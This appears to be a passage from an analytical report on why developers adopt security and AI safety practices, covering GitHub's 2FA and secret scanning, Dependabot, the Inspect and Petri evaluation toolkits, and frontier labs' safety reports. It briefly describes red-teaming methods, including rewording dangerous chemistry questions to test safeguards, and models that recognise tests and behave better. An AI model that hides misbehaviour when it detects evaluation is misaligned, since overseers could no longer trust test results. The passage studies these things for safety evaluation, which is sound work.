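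In the decision rule, the requirement mainly changed r, because people who refused would lose the use of their accounts. The 95% is therefore weak evidence about friction. But GitHub also tried to reduce friction (c). It redesigned the set-up process, offered more kinds of second factor, and asked users to check their settings after 28 days. The check helped 25% of them correct a mistake or replace a lost factor before they locked themselves out. Support requests about 2FA fell by a third even as many more people used it. Reducing friction probably made the requirement much less unpleasant, though it may not have determined whether people complied.

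IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024) notes that users often feel extra login steps get in the way of their work, so GitHub had reason to expect complaints, but the article describes relatively few setbacks. GitHub acknowledges that some people have no phone or cannot install software on the computer they use. Most developers may have already accepted the principle of 2FA. In *What Johnny thinks about using two-factor authentication on GitHub* (2024), a survey of 110 open-source developers, participants ranked 2FA for a project's owner among the most important protections. If developers generally agree, low voluntary uptake had more to do with putting off setup than with doubts about 2FA's value.

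The requirement let users choose a weak second factor, such as a code sent by text message. GitHub designed the set-up pages to steer them towards stronger ones, and the share using text messages fell by almost a quarter between early 2023 and early 2024.

### On by default: blocking leaked secrets

Programs often need passwords or access keys, called secrets, to use other services. If a programmer uploads code containing a secret to a public repository, attackers can find and use the secret within seconds. GitHub's push protection scans each upload and blocks it if it contains a recognisable secret. The programmer can then remove the secret or override the block by stating that it is a false alarm, that the secret is only for testing, or that they will fix the problem later. GitHub records false alarms and test secrets as closed alerts.

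GitHub first offered push protection to paying customers in April 2022. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reports that the feature prevented 17,000 potential leaks in its first 13 months and saved more than 95,000 hours of work replacing exposed secrets, or about 5.6 hours per leak. From August 2023, all users of GitHub's cloud service could opt in. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (February 29, 2024) announced that push protection was becoming the default for every upload to a public repository. Users can still turn it off in their settings.

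This default applies to the user's uploads to any public repository, so it still applies when they change projects, unlike the pension defaults that stopped applying when employees changed jobs. In March 2024, GitHub added a separate default for repositories. It covers new public repositories that belong to personal accounts, but not existing ones or those of organisations (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024).

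In 2025, GitHub reported that the default had blocked "millions of secrets" in public projects. This is far more than the earlier figure of 17,000, but that figure came from a much smaller group of paying customers. The number of people who opted in between August 2023 and February 2024 would make a better comparison.

Leaks also remained common, with more than 39 million across GitHub in 2024. GitHub had found just over 1 million in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year, a rate of about 6.5 million a year. The larger figure therefore probably includes leaks in private code, which the default did not cover. This suggests that a default for public uploads misses many leaks, not that push protection failed.

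It's unclear how often users override the block, which makes it hard to know how many blocked secrets stayed out of public view. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a page where organisations can see how many blocks their own members bypassed, but GitHub's announced platform-wide totals count only leaks and blocks.

Most users have good reason to cooperate. The password is usually their own or their employer's, so L is large, and removing it before the upload is much easier than replacing it afterwards. Most warnings are probably right. GitHub cites a comparison by researchers at North Carolina State University in which 75% of its scanner's findings were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. Push protection looks only for kinds of secret the scanner can recognise with high confidence, so its rate may be higher. Some users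 may also keep push protection on because they take the default as advice.

Blocking new leaks does not remove secrets that have already leaked. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 secrets. About 18,000 were in five repositories and were all inactive, and many had been made up for testing. The other 2,000 or so took most of the work, because staff had to find out which secrets still worked and who could replace them. Some repositories had no clear owner. GitHub enforced scanning everywhere with no way to opt out, and made the clean-up one of the standards it used to measure its engineering teams. GitHub had no open alerts after nine months. Turning on the scanner was easier than getting staff to act on the results, which required named owners and pressure from management.

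### Optional: Dependabot

Most software relies on packages that other people maintain, called dependencies. When someone finds a security flaw in a package, every project that uses it has to move to a repaired version. GitHub's Dependabot can propose this change as a pull request, which a maintainer can accept, or merge, with a click. Its security updates respond to known flaws, while its version updates offer each new release even if the old one had no flaw. Version updates require a configuration file in the project. Security updates depend on a setting, and GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* advises maintainers to confirm that the setting is on before relying on these updates.

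Even popular projects often leave optional security features unused. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found a Dependabot configuration file in 1,529 of 9,165 highly rated repositories (16.7%). Some of the others may have used a rival program or only security updates. *Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (Angermeir, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2021) examined 8,423 open-source projects that were run mainly by company employees and already tested their code automatically. Only 6.83% included any security tool in those tests.

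Projects that use Dependabot accept most of its pull requests. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied about 540,000 of them in 1,823 projects. Maintainers merged 70.1% of ordinary updates. They merged 73.7% of security updates in projects with a configuration file and 76.0% in projects without one at the time. These rates are similar to the fix rate for Infer's warnings in code review. They are probably higher than the average for all projects, because the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests.

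The merge rate also misses some repairs. The researchers looked at ten proposals that somebody had responded to but not merged. Dependabot had closed nine of them itself, because a newer version had come out or a maintainer had done the update by hand.

Security updates took an average of 3.5 to 8.2 days to merge, compared with 1.8 days for ordinary updates, although 73% of the developers surveyed said they prioritized security updates. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that developers consider some of the flaws irrelevant. One respondent wanted Dependabot to ignore flaws in packages that are used only during development and never reach the finished product.

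Dependabot seems to keep projects more up to date. In 613 JavaScript projects, the average dependency was 74 days behind its latest release three months before the project adopted Dependabot, 49 days behind at adoption and 25 days behind three months later. Because the delay was already falling before adoption, many of these projects were probably updating their dependencies anyway. But a statistical model that accounted for the earlier trend still showed a sudden drop at adoption.

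Dependabot also generated many notifications. It had opened a median of 204 pull requests per project, and nearly a third of the developers surveyed said it often opened more than they could handle. Half had adjusted it to reduce notifications. By early 2022, 206 of the 1,823 projects had stopped using it. Only 27 gave reasons, most commonly too many notifications, which nine cited. Even so, 141 of the 206 switched to another update program or built their own automation, so most still wanted automatic updates.

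### The cooldown setting

Fast updates can also spread malicious code. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving away login details and published malicious versions of packages downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The community caught them within about two hours, but a program that offers every new release immediately could have proposed them to many projects by then. Maintainers who accepted those updates without reading them, or had software accept them automatically, would have installed the malicious code.

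Dependabot's cooldown setting, which GitHub introduced as an option in July 2025, makes it wait a chosen number of days before it proposes a new release. Tanaka and colleagues followed 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that only 135 (9.2%) had tried the setting by the end of April 2026. Adopters tended to be busier projects, with a median of 54 Dependabot proposals over the period, compared with 19 for the rest.

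Most Dependabot cooldown configurations were simple. A repository can have separate settings for each package system, such as npm, and the researchers found 251 such configurations with a cooldown. Of these, 244 set a general delay, and 157 of those (64.3%) chose seven days. Fewer than 10% set different delays for major and minor updates, and several that had started with separate delays later removed them. No repository removed the cooldown permanently, but three removed it temporarily because Dependabot had stopped working properly.

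Another tool often prompted the decision. The researchers read the discussion around each of the 135 adoptions and found 75 with purely security-related motives. In 43 of the 75, a maintainer was responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that checks files for risky settings. The linter largely identified the problem and the remedy for these maintainers. The protection is the same whether they thought carefully about malicious releases or just wanted the warning to go away, whereas the quality of a model card's section on risks would depend on how carefully its writer thought about them.

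On July 14, 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot version updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can choose another delay or opt out, and security updates still arrive immediately. The data from Tanaka and colleagues end before this change, so they cannot show how many projects opted out. But projects that already used version updates could now benefit from the cooldown without knowing about the setting.

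### Practices that need people's time

*Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 75 npm developers which security practices they followed. Sixty used 2FA on their npm account, 49 scanned automatically for known flaws and 43 used a security linter. Only 29 reviewed their code for security before publishing, and 18 provided security training for their team.

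The order of the practices fits the friction hypothesis, since the common ones take little time after set-up. Time constraints were also the most common obstacle, cited by 49 of the developers. But convenience doesn't fully explain the order, because npm requires 2FA, the most common practice, from some maintainers, and developers who work alone have no team to train. Of the 1,000 people invited, 75 gave usable responses, so people who care about security are probably overrepresented.

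The developers ranked seven possible improvements, putting better detection of flaws first and tools that generate repairs automatically last. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because automatic repairs should have been popular if effort were the only problem. Peruma and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust these tools. A bad repair can break a working package, and the maintainer will have to deal with the complaints.

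### Alert fatigue and empty compliance

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many false or unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention to them. How often a feature interrupts its users matters as much as whether it is on by default. Push protection interrupts users only when they are about to leak a secret. Dependabot opens a pull request whenever a dependency has a new release, so even well-run projects receive them regularly. In the npm survey, 35 of the 75 developers complained of false alarms from security tools, and only 30 were satisfied with the available tools. A default that generates many weak warnings can lose users' trust, as FindBugs did at Google, and make the strong warnings less effective.

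People can also comply emptily, satisfying a check without getting the protection. This is most likely when the check only tests whether a file or setting exists. Tanaka and colleagues found four repositories whose Dependabot file was still GitHub's unedited template and covered no packages. In another, the cooldown setting was misspelled, so the four-day delay listed in the file never took effect. Measuring tools can have the same flaw. Zahan and Williams (2025) point out in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* that Scorecard, which rates projects on their security practices, used to give full marks for safe automated workflows to projects that had none.

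Zahan and Williams compared about 146,000 npm packages and found that those with higher overall security scores had fewer known flaws and updated their dependencies sooner, even among projects with similar characteristics. The results for individual practices were mixed, and some were associated with better results on one measure but worse results on another. A platform that required every practice on the list would probably impose some work with little benefit.

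Supporters of defaults can reply that these failures come from bad tuning, and that a platform can do the tuning once for everybody. GitHub chose three days for the cooldown after reviewing 21 attacks, in many of which the community caught the malicious release within hours. An individual maintainer would have needed hours of research to make the same choice. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that the delay does little against malicious code that lies dormant for weeks. GitHub also worked with more than 180 companies that issue access keys so that its scanner could recognise the keys accurately, which no single project could have done.

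Developers of shared packages can also take on security work for the programmers who use them. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, studied sandboxing, which limits the damage a program can do if an attacker takes it over but often requires programmers to restructure their code. Depending on the operating system, only 0.14% to 1.48% of packages used sandboxing directly, but 17% to 45% relied on another package that did. The second range overstates the protection, because the sandboxed package may handle only a small part of the work.

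Central tuning works best when projects have similar needs. Three days is a reasonable delay for nearly any package, and a leaked password is bad for everyone. But a test for harmful advice would need different thresholds for a medical chatbot and a video game, so each product's developer would still have to do much of the tuning.

### What each approach achieved

| Level of uptake | 2FA (required) | Push protection (default) | Dependabot (optional) |
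|---|---|---|---|
| Done at all | Nearly 95% of those told to use it | All uploads to public repositories, unless the user opts out | Configuration file in 16.7% of popular repositories |
| Done completely | Many users not yet selected | Only recognisable secrets in new uploads | Depends on each project's settings |
| Done well | Some users still rely on text messages | Probably few false alarms | Useful but often noisy |
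| Acted on | Nothing more to do after login | Override rate unclear | 70% to 76% of proposals merged in active projects |

The 2FA requirement had the clearest result, partly because 2FA involves so little judgment. GitHub can check at every login that the second factor works, and nobody has to interpret a finding. Dependabot had the lowest uptake but worked well for people who had chosen it. If GitHub turned on version updates for every project, many more projects would receive proposed updates, but the share merged would probably fall because the new users would include people who had never wanted them.

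Two conditions made GitHub's changes much easier. First, GitHub controlled steps that programmers couldn't avoid, since they have to log in and upload code to contribute to a project there. Moving to another site would have meant leaving their collaborators and users behind. Second, the protections rarely embarrassed anyone. Using 2FA doesn't reveal anything embarrassing, and a programmer who nearly uploads a password sees a warning before the password becomes public. Even when Dependabot proposes a security update, by default only the project's administrators see the banner that identifies it as one.

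Hugging Face has similar control over models that developers share publicly, but not over those that companies offer only through their own websites. It could refuse to publish a model without a model card, and software could check that every section contains some text. But a stock sentence about possible bias would pass that check, much as the unedited template counted as a Dependabot configuration. A requirement to publish safety results would also lack the privacy that made GitHub's features easy to accept. A short safety test that runs at upload and shows the result only to the developer would be closer to push protection. Developers would have little reason to switch it off, but the model's users would not see the result.

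## Ready-made safety tests for developers who build on models

Many engineers who ship AI products have never trained a model from scratch. They download an existing one or pay for access to a company's model, then build it into something like a customer-service chatbot. The supplier may have tested the model, but not the chatbot. These engineers, known as downstream developers, can now get free packages of safety tests that take only a few commands to run. If effort is their main obstacle, such packages should make a large difference.

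### What downstream developers test

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, a survey and incident records. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them, plus five developers from their own network. Two interviews produced nothing useful, which left 16. The researchers then surveyed 86 developers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm from AI.

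When the interviewers asked the 16 developers about "AI safety", 13 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output, eight raised privacy leaks, and eight raised unreliability, such as made-up answers. Only six mentioned people using the software irresponsibly or for something it wasn't meant to do, but 30.9% of the recorded incidents involved this. In one typical case, a company let software lay off employees without anyone checking the decisions.

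The survey only weakly supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that developers pay too little attention to misuse. Irresponsible use got the lowest score for importance, but that score was 4.21 out of 5 and the highest was 4.56. Respondents rated almost everything as very important, so it is hard to tell from the scores what they would do first.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees said they tested for failures in some way. In the survey, only 16% gave low priority to tests for problems in the model's behavior, and 27% gave low priority to tests related to misuse. These numbers look much better than the 14.2% of product managers who had done any red teaming in the survey by Smith and colleagues, but that survey asked different questions of different people. "Testing" can also mean very little. One interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers looked safe, while another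 scored answers automatically and had people review the worst ones. Both would count as testing, so the survey is better evidence of whether developers test at all than of how well they test.

The developers define safety broadly, which also makes it hard to count how many teams test for safety separately from quality. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy fails on both safety and quality.

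Only five of the 16 interviewees described reading up on a model's risks and robustness before choosing it, and eight trusted the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have handled such problems. One said of Meta's models that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". In the decision rule, these developers set p close to zero because they assume that someone else has already found the faults. This is partly reasonable, since a large supplier can afford far more testing than a small team. But Meta can't know what instructions a developer will give the model, which private files it will have access to, or who will use it.

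### The obstacles they name

The survey also asked whether various obstacles made it harder to deal with AI failures.

| Obstacle | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is hard to see why a model behaves as it does | 87% |
| Lack of technical knowledge | 86% |
| Lack of suitable benchmarks and measures | 85% |
| Too few staff | 83% |
| Unclear policies | 79% |
| Lack of money and time | 74% |
| Safety measures make the product worse or slower | 64% |

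Lack of money and time ranked near the bottom, which counts somewhat against the simplest form of the friction hypothesis. But the differences are small, and having too few staff is partly a lack of time. The list came from the interviews and had no item for weak rewards or for managers who don't want bad news, so the survey can't show how much incentives matter.

A packaged suite could save developers time and also give them tests and a way to score them. One interviewee complained that there was no metric to decide whether a model was safe enough. Another had to build the evaluation data in-house and found its quality hard to control. A package would help less with unclear policies. One developer's company banned "untrusted" software libraries without properly defining the term, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself what the rule meant.

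### What a package does and what it leaves

The British government's AI Security Institute released a free toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. It runs tests on a model, scores the answers and keeps detailed records. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Many measure abilities such as coding and reasoning, so a developer who wants safety tests has to find them among the rest.

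Petri, which runs on Inspect, tests behavior in longer conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with the stated aim of getting more people to audit models. Building such a test by hand took substantial engineering work, because researchers had to set up an environment, write test cases and devise a way to score them. Anthropic's *Overview*, an early guide to the tool, lists "Minutes to test a new idea, not weeks" as the first selling point. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

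Installation takes one command, and developers also need an access key for each company whose models they use. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so most teams don't have to write their own connection. They may still need permission to spend money and to send the test material to an outside company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* also warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so developers whose products depend on the same account have good reason to be careful.

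Choosing the tests takes more thought. Petri has more than 170 built-in scenarios, each a short description of a situation. One tests whether the model flatters the ideas of a user who appears to be having a manic episode. Developers can run all of the scenarios, select those on a subject such as flattery, or write their own. Running all of them avoids the choice but costs more and may produce many results that are irrelevant to the product.

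Petri then uses three AI models. An auditor model reads the scenario, invents a user and talks to the target, the model under test, for up to 30 turns. It can also simulate tools, such as an email program, and go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model reads the whole record and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 criteria, including flattery and dangerous behavior. The developer doesn't have to write the conversations or build a fake email system.

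Ready-made tests save a lot of work, but their simulated setting may not resemble the developer's product. A chatbot's behavior depends on its standing instructions and the software around the model, as well as the model. According to Anthropic, Petri's third version has an add-on, Dish, that runs tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software, though someone still has to connect these to Dish. A developer who skips this step tests the supplier's model again and learns little about the product.

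The tests need little attention while they run. AISI's *Running Evals* explains that users can limit the time, tokens and money a run may use, and that Inspect can retry tests automatically after a failure. A full set of Petri conversations typically takes a few hours. The developer has to pick the models for the three roles, and a poor choice can spoil the results. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises using the strongest available model as the judge, because a weaker one gives noisier scores that can hide real differences.

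The scores come with a summary and references to particular messages, so an engineer can check a worrying score without reading the entire conversation. But the engineer first needs to check whether the test worked. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* lists several ways it can go wrong: the auditor may have failed to set up a coherent situation, the two models may have got stuck repeating themselves, the scenario may have been implausible, or the target may have realised that it was in a test. An engineer who looks only at the average score would miss these problems. The guide advises opening the record of a suspicious run and checking it by hand before drawing conclusions.

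A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a good score can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made test scenarios more realistic and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the two changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in signs that Claude models recognized the test. But the added realism also made the planted opportunities for bad behavior less obvious, so some models missed them and never faced the choice being tested.

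Developers are left to decide almost entirely for themselves what to do with the results. Petri's scores have no pass mark, and Anthropic says their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out a given behavior. An average deception score of 2 could come from a harmless product or from one that tells serious lies in a few situations. Comparing scores is more informative, as long as the scenarios, auditor and judge stay the same. A team could use comparisons to choose between two models or to see whether new instructions made its chatbot worse, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the better option is safe enough.

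### What it costs

To see how much of the cost is left, suppose a team has built a chatbot on Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's mid-priced models, and runs 170 Petri scenarios three times each, for a total of 510 conversations. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, which lists them per token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. All the token counts, hours and wages below are assumptions.

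Assume that each conversation lasts the full 30 turns and that the auditor and the chatbot each write 500 tokens per turn. Both have to reread the conversation every time. It grows to 30,000 tokens, so its average length is about 15,000, and each of the two models reads

30 × 15,000 = 450,000 tokens

The judge reads 40,000 tokens, including its instructions, and writes 4,000.

| Role | Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Tokens read / written | Cost per conversation |
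|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 450,000 / 15,000 | $1.05 |
| Chatbot | Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 450,000 / 15,000 | $1.05 |
| Judge | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 40,000 / 4,000 | $0.48 |

At $2.58 per conversation, the whole run costs about $1,316. Most of this pays for rereading, and Anthropic offers a large discount on text that a model has just read. If the discount applied throughout, the total would fall to about $520. The example leaves out the auditor's private reasoning, which would raise the cost.

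Staff time adds $2,050, at an assumed $100 an hour. Connecting Petri to the chatbot takes 8 hours. If a tenth of the conversations look worrying and each takes 10 minutes to check, checking them takes 8.5 hours. Deciding what to change takes another 4 hours. These 20.5 hours account for 61% of the total cost without the discount and 80% with it. The estimate excludes repairing the chatbot.

The result depends most on how many conversations the engineer reads. Reading all 510 at the same pace would take 85 hours and cost $8,500. An engineer who skipped the reading would avoid that cost but would not know whether the tests had worked.

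Coding agents may further reduce the time testing takes. Inspect has an add-on that helps them monitor a run, read the records and analyse the results, and an agent could probably do much of the setup too. But a person has to decide how much bad advice is acceptable in a product, and better tools don't make that decision much faster.

Simpler tests cost much less. Asking a fixed list of 1,000 single questions three times, with 500 tokens per question and 500 per answer, would cost $18 on Sonnet 5.5, before scoring. At that price, cost is unlikely to be why a company skips the test. Cost matters more in large automated searches for weaknesses, where software tries many thousands of variations. A practitioner quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stressed efficiency in such searches because of what model providers charge.

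### Who uses these tools

The best-documented users are organisations that test models professionally. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect because the toolkit had features that Apollo said "would take us months to build ourselves". AISI also reports that METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect and that other governments have adopted it. Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

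This is good evidence that the tools save effort for people who were already going to run tests, but poor evidence that they get other people to start testing. Apollo replaced one testing system with another, and evaluating models is its business, so pL + r was already large. The reports also come from organisations that make or use the tools, and they have no comparison group. To find out whether easier tools lead more product teams to run tests, a company could give a working setup to a random half of its teams, then count how many in each half ran the tests, read the results and changed something.

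In June 2026, AISI published a guide to what large-scale evaluation needs besides the tests themselves, such as a safe place to run untrusted code, control over spending and enough computing power. AISI observed that nearly every serious evaluation team had been building these from scratch. A team with one chatbot needs much less, but a team whose product can run code or send emails needs some of these things.

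Tests could also run by default. An Inspect test starts with a single command, so a team can add it to the automatic checks that already run whenever someone changes the code. Running ten Petri scenarios once would cost about $26 under the assumptions above, or $10 with the discount. But having the option is not enough. Few of the company-run projects that Angermeir and colleagues examined had added even a security tool to their automatic checks, though security tools are older and better known than AI safety tests.

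Automatic runs of this kind would be harder to get right than Infer's checks at Facebook. The auditor improvises its messages, so an unchanged chatbot can do well one day and badly the next. If the results of ten conversations could block a change, engineers would soon see blocks unrelated to their work and might lose trust in the tests, as Google's engineers did with FindBugs. More repeats would make the results steadier but also slower and more expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run a few cheap, stable questions on every change and the long conversations overnight or before a release, with a named person to read the results.

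Earlier free AI ethics tools for developers had disappointing results. Gao and colleagues cite research which found that downstream developers had difficulty using ethics checklists such as Deon. They also describe a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people trying to bring AI ethics into technology companies. The interviewees' teams kept changing, their companies' practices had little to do with the stated principles, and ethical concerns had low priority. A better checklist would not have given these people a stable team or the authority to delay a product.

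Easy-to-use tools can also make selective reporting easier. Petri produces 38 scores, so a team could report only the favorable ones, as some practitioners did with fairness toolkits, unless it had to decide beforehand which scores mattered.

### Tests that fit the package or the product

The main objection to ready-made suites is that developers will run whatever tests are included, whether or not they fit the product. For example, Petri's newer scenarios include AI agents that collude with one another and a model that can call on another model with no safeguards. These scenarios make sense for a frontier developer, but a shop with a chatbot has more reason to worry about the chatbot revealing a customer's address. A good result on collusion could give the shop's managers unwarranted confidence.

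Interviewees in Gao and colleagues' study described the same gap. One said that public benchmarks often don't match the subjects relevant to a project. Another had to rewrite questions that assumed American culture before testing a model for people elsewhere. A third worked on speech recognition for children in several rural areas, and the team asked local organisations to help record the children's accents. A general suite, however large, would be very unlikely to include those accents.

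A test's language can also limit what it finds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes JailBench, a set of Chinese test questions that exposed serious weaknesses missed by tests designed around English. A Chinese company that ran only the English tests would have got a result that was accurate for what they covered but still misleading.

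Supporters of packaged tools can reply, with good reason, that the package is only a starting point. Before Petri, a developer who wanted to test an unusual situation had to build the whole test, but now a paragraph describing the situation is enough. For example, the developer of a clinic's booking chatbot could describe a worried patient who keeps asking for a dose of medicine, and the auditor would play the patient. Unlike a fixed list of questions, Petri therefore makes relevant tests much easier to write, even though it also makes irrelevant ones easy to run.

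Writing a good paragraph still takes skill. Anthropic advises brainstorming widely, discarding redundant or unclear drafts, trying the rest on several models, then reading the conversations and revising. When its researchers left a scenario vague, the auditor often filled the gaps with unrealistic details. Developers also have to think of the danger before they can test for it. One interviewee admitted to testing for known problems but not for unexpected ones.

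Software can help a little with that. The same review of red teaming describes ASTRAL, a program that automatically generates new test questions and brought out substantially more unsafe behavior than fixed sets did. According to lessons the review cites from red teaming 100 AI products, automation widens coverage but people remain indispensable. A generator can produce a thousand variations on a dangerous request, but somebody has to supply the context, such as that a clinic's patients are mostly elderly or that the chatbot can see their prescriptions.

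Before the first run, a package could prompt the developer to name the product's users, the private information the product can reach and the worst thing it could plausibly do, then draft scenarios from the answers. This would deliberately add perhaps half an hour of friction. Some developers would type a few words to get past the questions, as they do with model cards, but even a short honest answer would give the auditor information that no built-in scenario contains.

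## Safety tests and release reports at frontier AI companies

The companies that train the most capable models have much less need for free test kits and form-filling tools. They employ safety specialists, have large amounts of computing power and can hire outside experts, so the burdens that stop a small team should barely slow them down. Yet several have published safety reports late, and others have published almost nothing. Friction could still explain part of this, because even a well-funded company can run short of time before a launch. But a missing report can also mean that a company didn't run the tests, or that it ran them and kept the results private.

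### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three earlier promises that this appeared to break. In July 2023, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that called for public reporting of capabilities and limitations. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with an exception for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion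 to the public benefit.

On April 2, Google told Fortune magazine that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a model card. It published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a longer technical report in June.

If Google's statement was accurate, the tests were finished and can't explain the delay. Google still had to write up, check and approve the results for publication, which can take weeks in a large company, particularly if reviewers have to remove details that might help someone build a weapon. But Google also had to check its benchmark scores, and those were ready on launch day. It had labelled the March version experimental, which may have given staff a reason to treat the card as not yet due, although the public could already use the model.

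Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model, though it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Friction doesn't explain the silence, because answering yes or no would have taken almost no effort (c, the effort term in the decision rule, was close to zero). Google may have had a confidentiality agreement or may have disliked the answer.

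Other companies had similar problems that year. OpenAI released Deep Research, a research assistant, weeks before publishing its system card. Meta's safety report for Llama 4 drew criticism for being short and lacking detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

### A count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results.

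| What the developer had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety disclosure | 44 | 5.1% |
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

The other 813 releases had no safety disclosure. SemiAnalysis could count only public disclosures, and the companies may have run tests privately. The review also covered only Chinese companies, so it can't show how American companies compare.

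The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and a full report for every one would be a heavy burden. Many releases were probably small variants of a larger model, but the overall percentage gives them the same weight as flagship models. Friction could therefore explain many of the gaps, but it is a weaker explanation for a company's most important models, which get far more staff time and publicity. A developer could also cover a family of models in one report and state which results apply to which version.

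At least some private testing has taken place. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of them as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymised. The developers didn't have to build or run these tests, so naming the models in the results would have taken little extra work. Companies may have agreed to take part only if the results were anonymised. If so, CAICT accepted less disclosure in order to test more models, as the liability explanation would predict.

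### What the reports contain

A report published on time can still leave out test results that readers need. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test each model before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. Their comparison covers models from 2024 and early 2025.

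| Model | Tests before safeguards | Tests after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version that Anthropic did not clearly define | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | One vague sentence | One vague sentence |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Bowen and colleagues then ran a rough version of both tests themselves. They asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then reworded the questions as requests from someone trying to build a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the first result would have made the two models look equally risky.

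The researchers did this without access to the models' unprotected versions. The developers had that access and far more money, so the effort of a basic test is a poor reason for leaving one side out. But serious tests for weapons risks cost much more, and the researchers call theirs a proof of concept.

Anthropic's recent cards cover much more. Anthropic dated the Mythos 5.1 card September 1, 2026, the day of the launch. The card covers severe risks, ordinary harmful requests and the model's tendencies to misbehave, and it includes outside testing by METR. It also covers attempts to get around the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of the same model. Bowen and colleagues had found this kind of test missing.

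Some of the results are unflattering. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from the model's own misbehavior to "low". For the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also listed corrections made after publication, so readers can see, for example, that it changed the same risk rating from "low" to "very low".

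These admissions are hard to reconcile with the simplest incentive explanation, that companies publish only good news. Anthropic may gain more from a reputation for candor than it loses from publishing a few bad scores, and laws in California and the EU now require some reporting. In the decision rule, r can therefore be positive even when the result is unflattering.

The reports also follow one another quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated June 30. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 followed 24 days later, and the card for Mythos 5.1 came 39 days after that. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the release of those two models to November 9. That makes at least four reports in just over four months, so the o1-era complaint about having more and more cards to write is believable.

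Reusing text makes this easier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who had questioned the o1 card, found no meaningful differences between the summary of the model's training and earlier versions of that section. Copying a description is reasonable when the facts haven't changed, but each new model needs its own test results.

### Time, access and money

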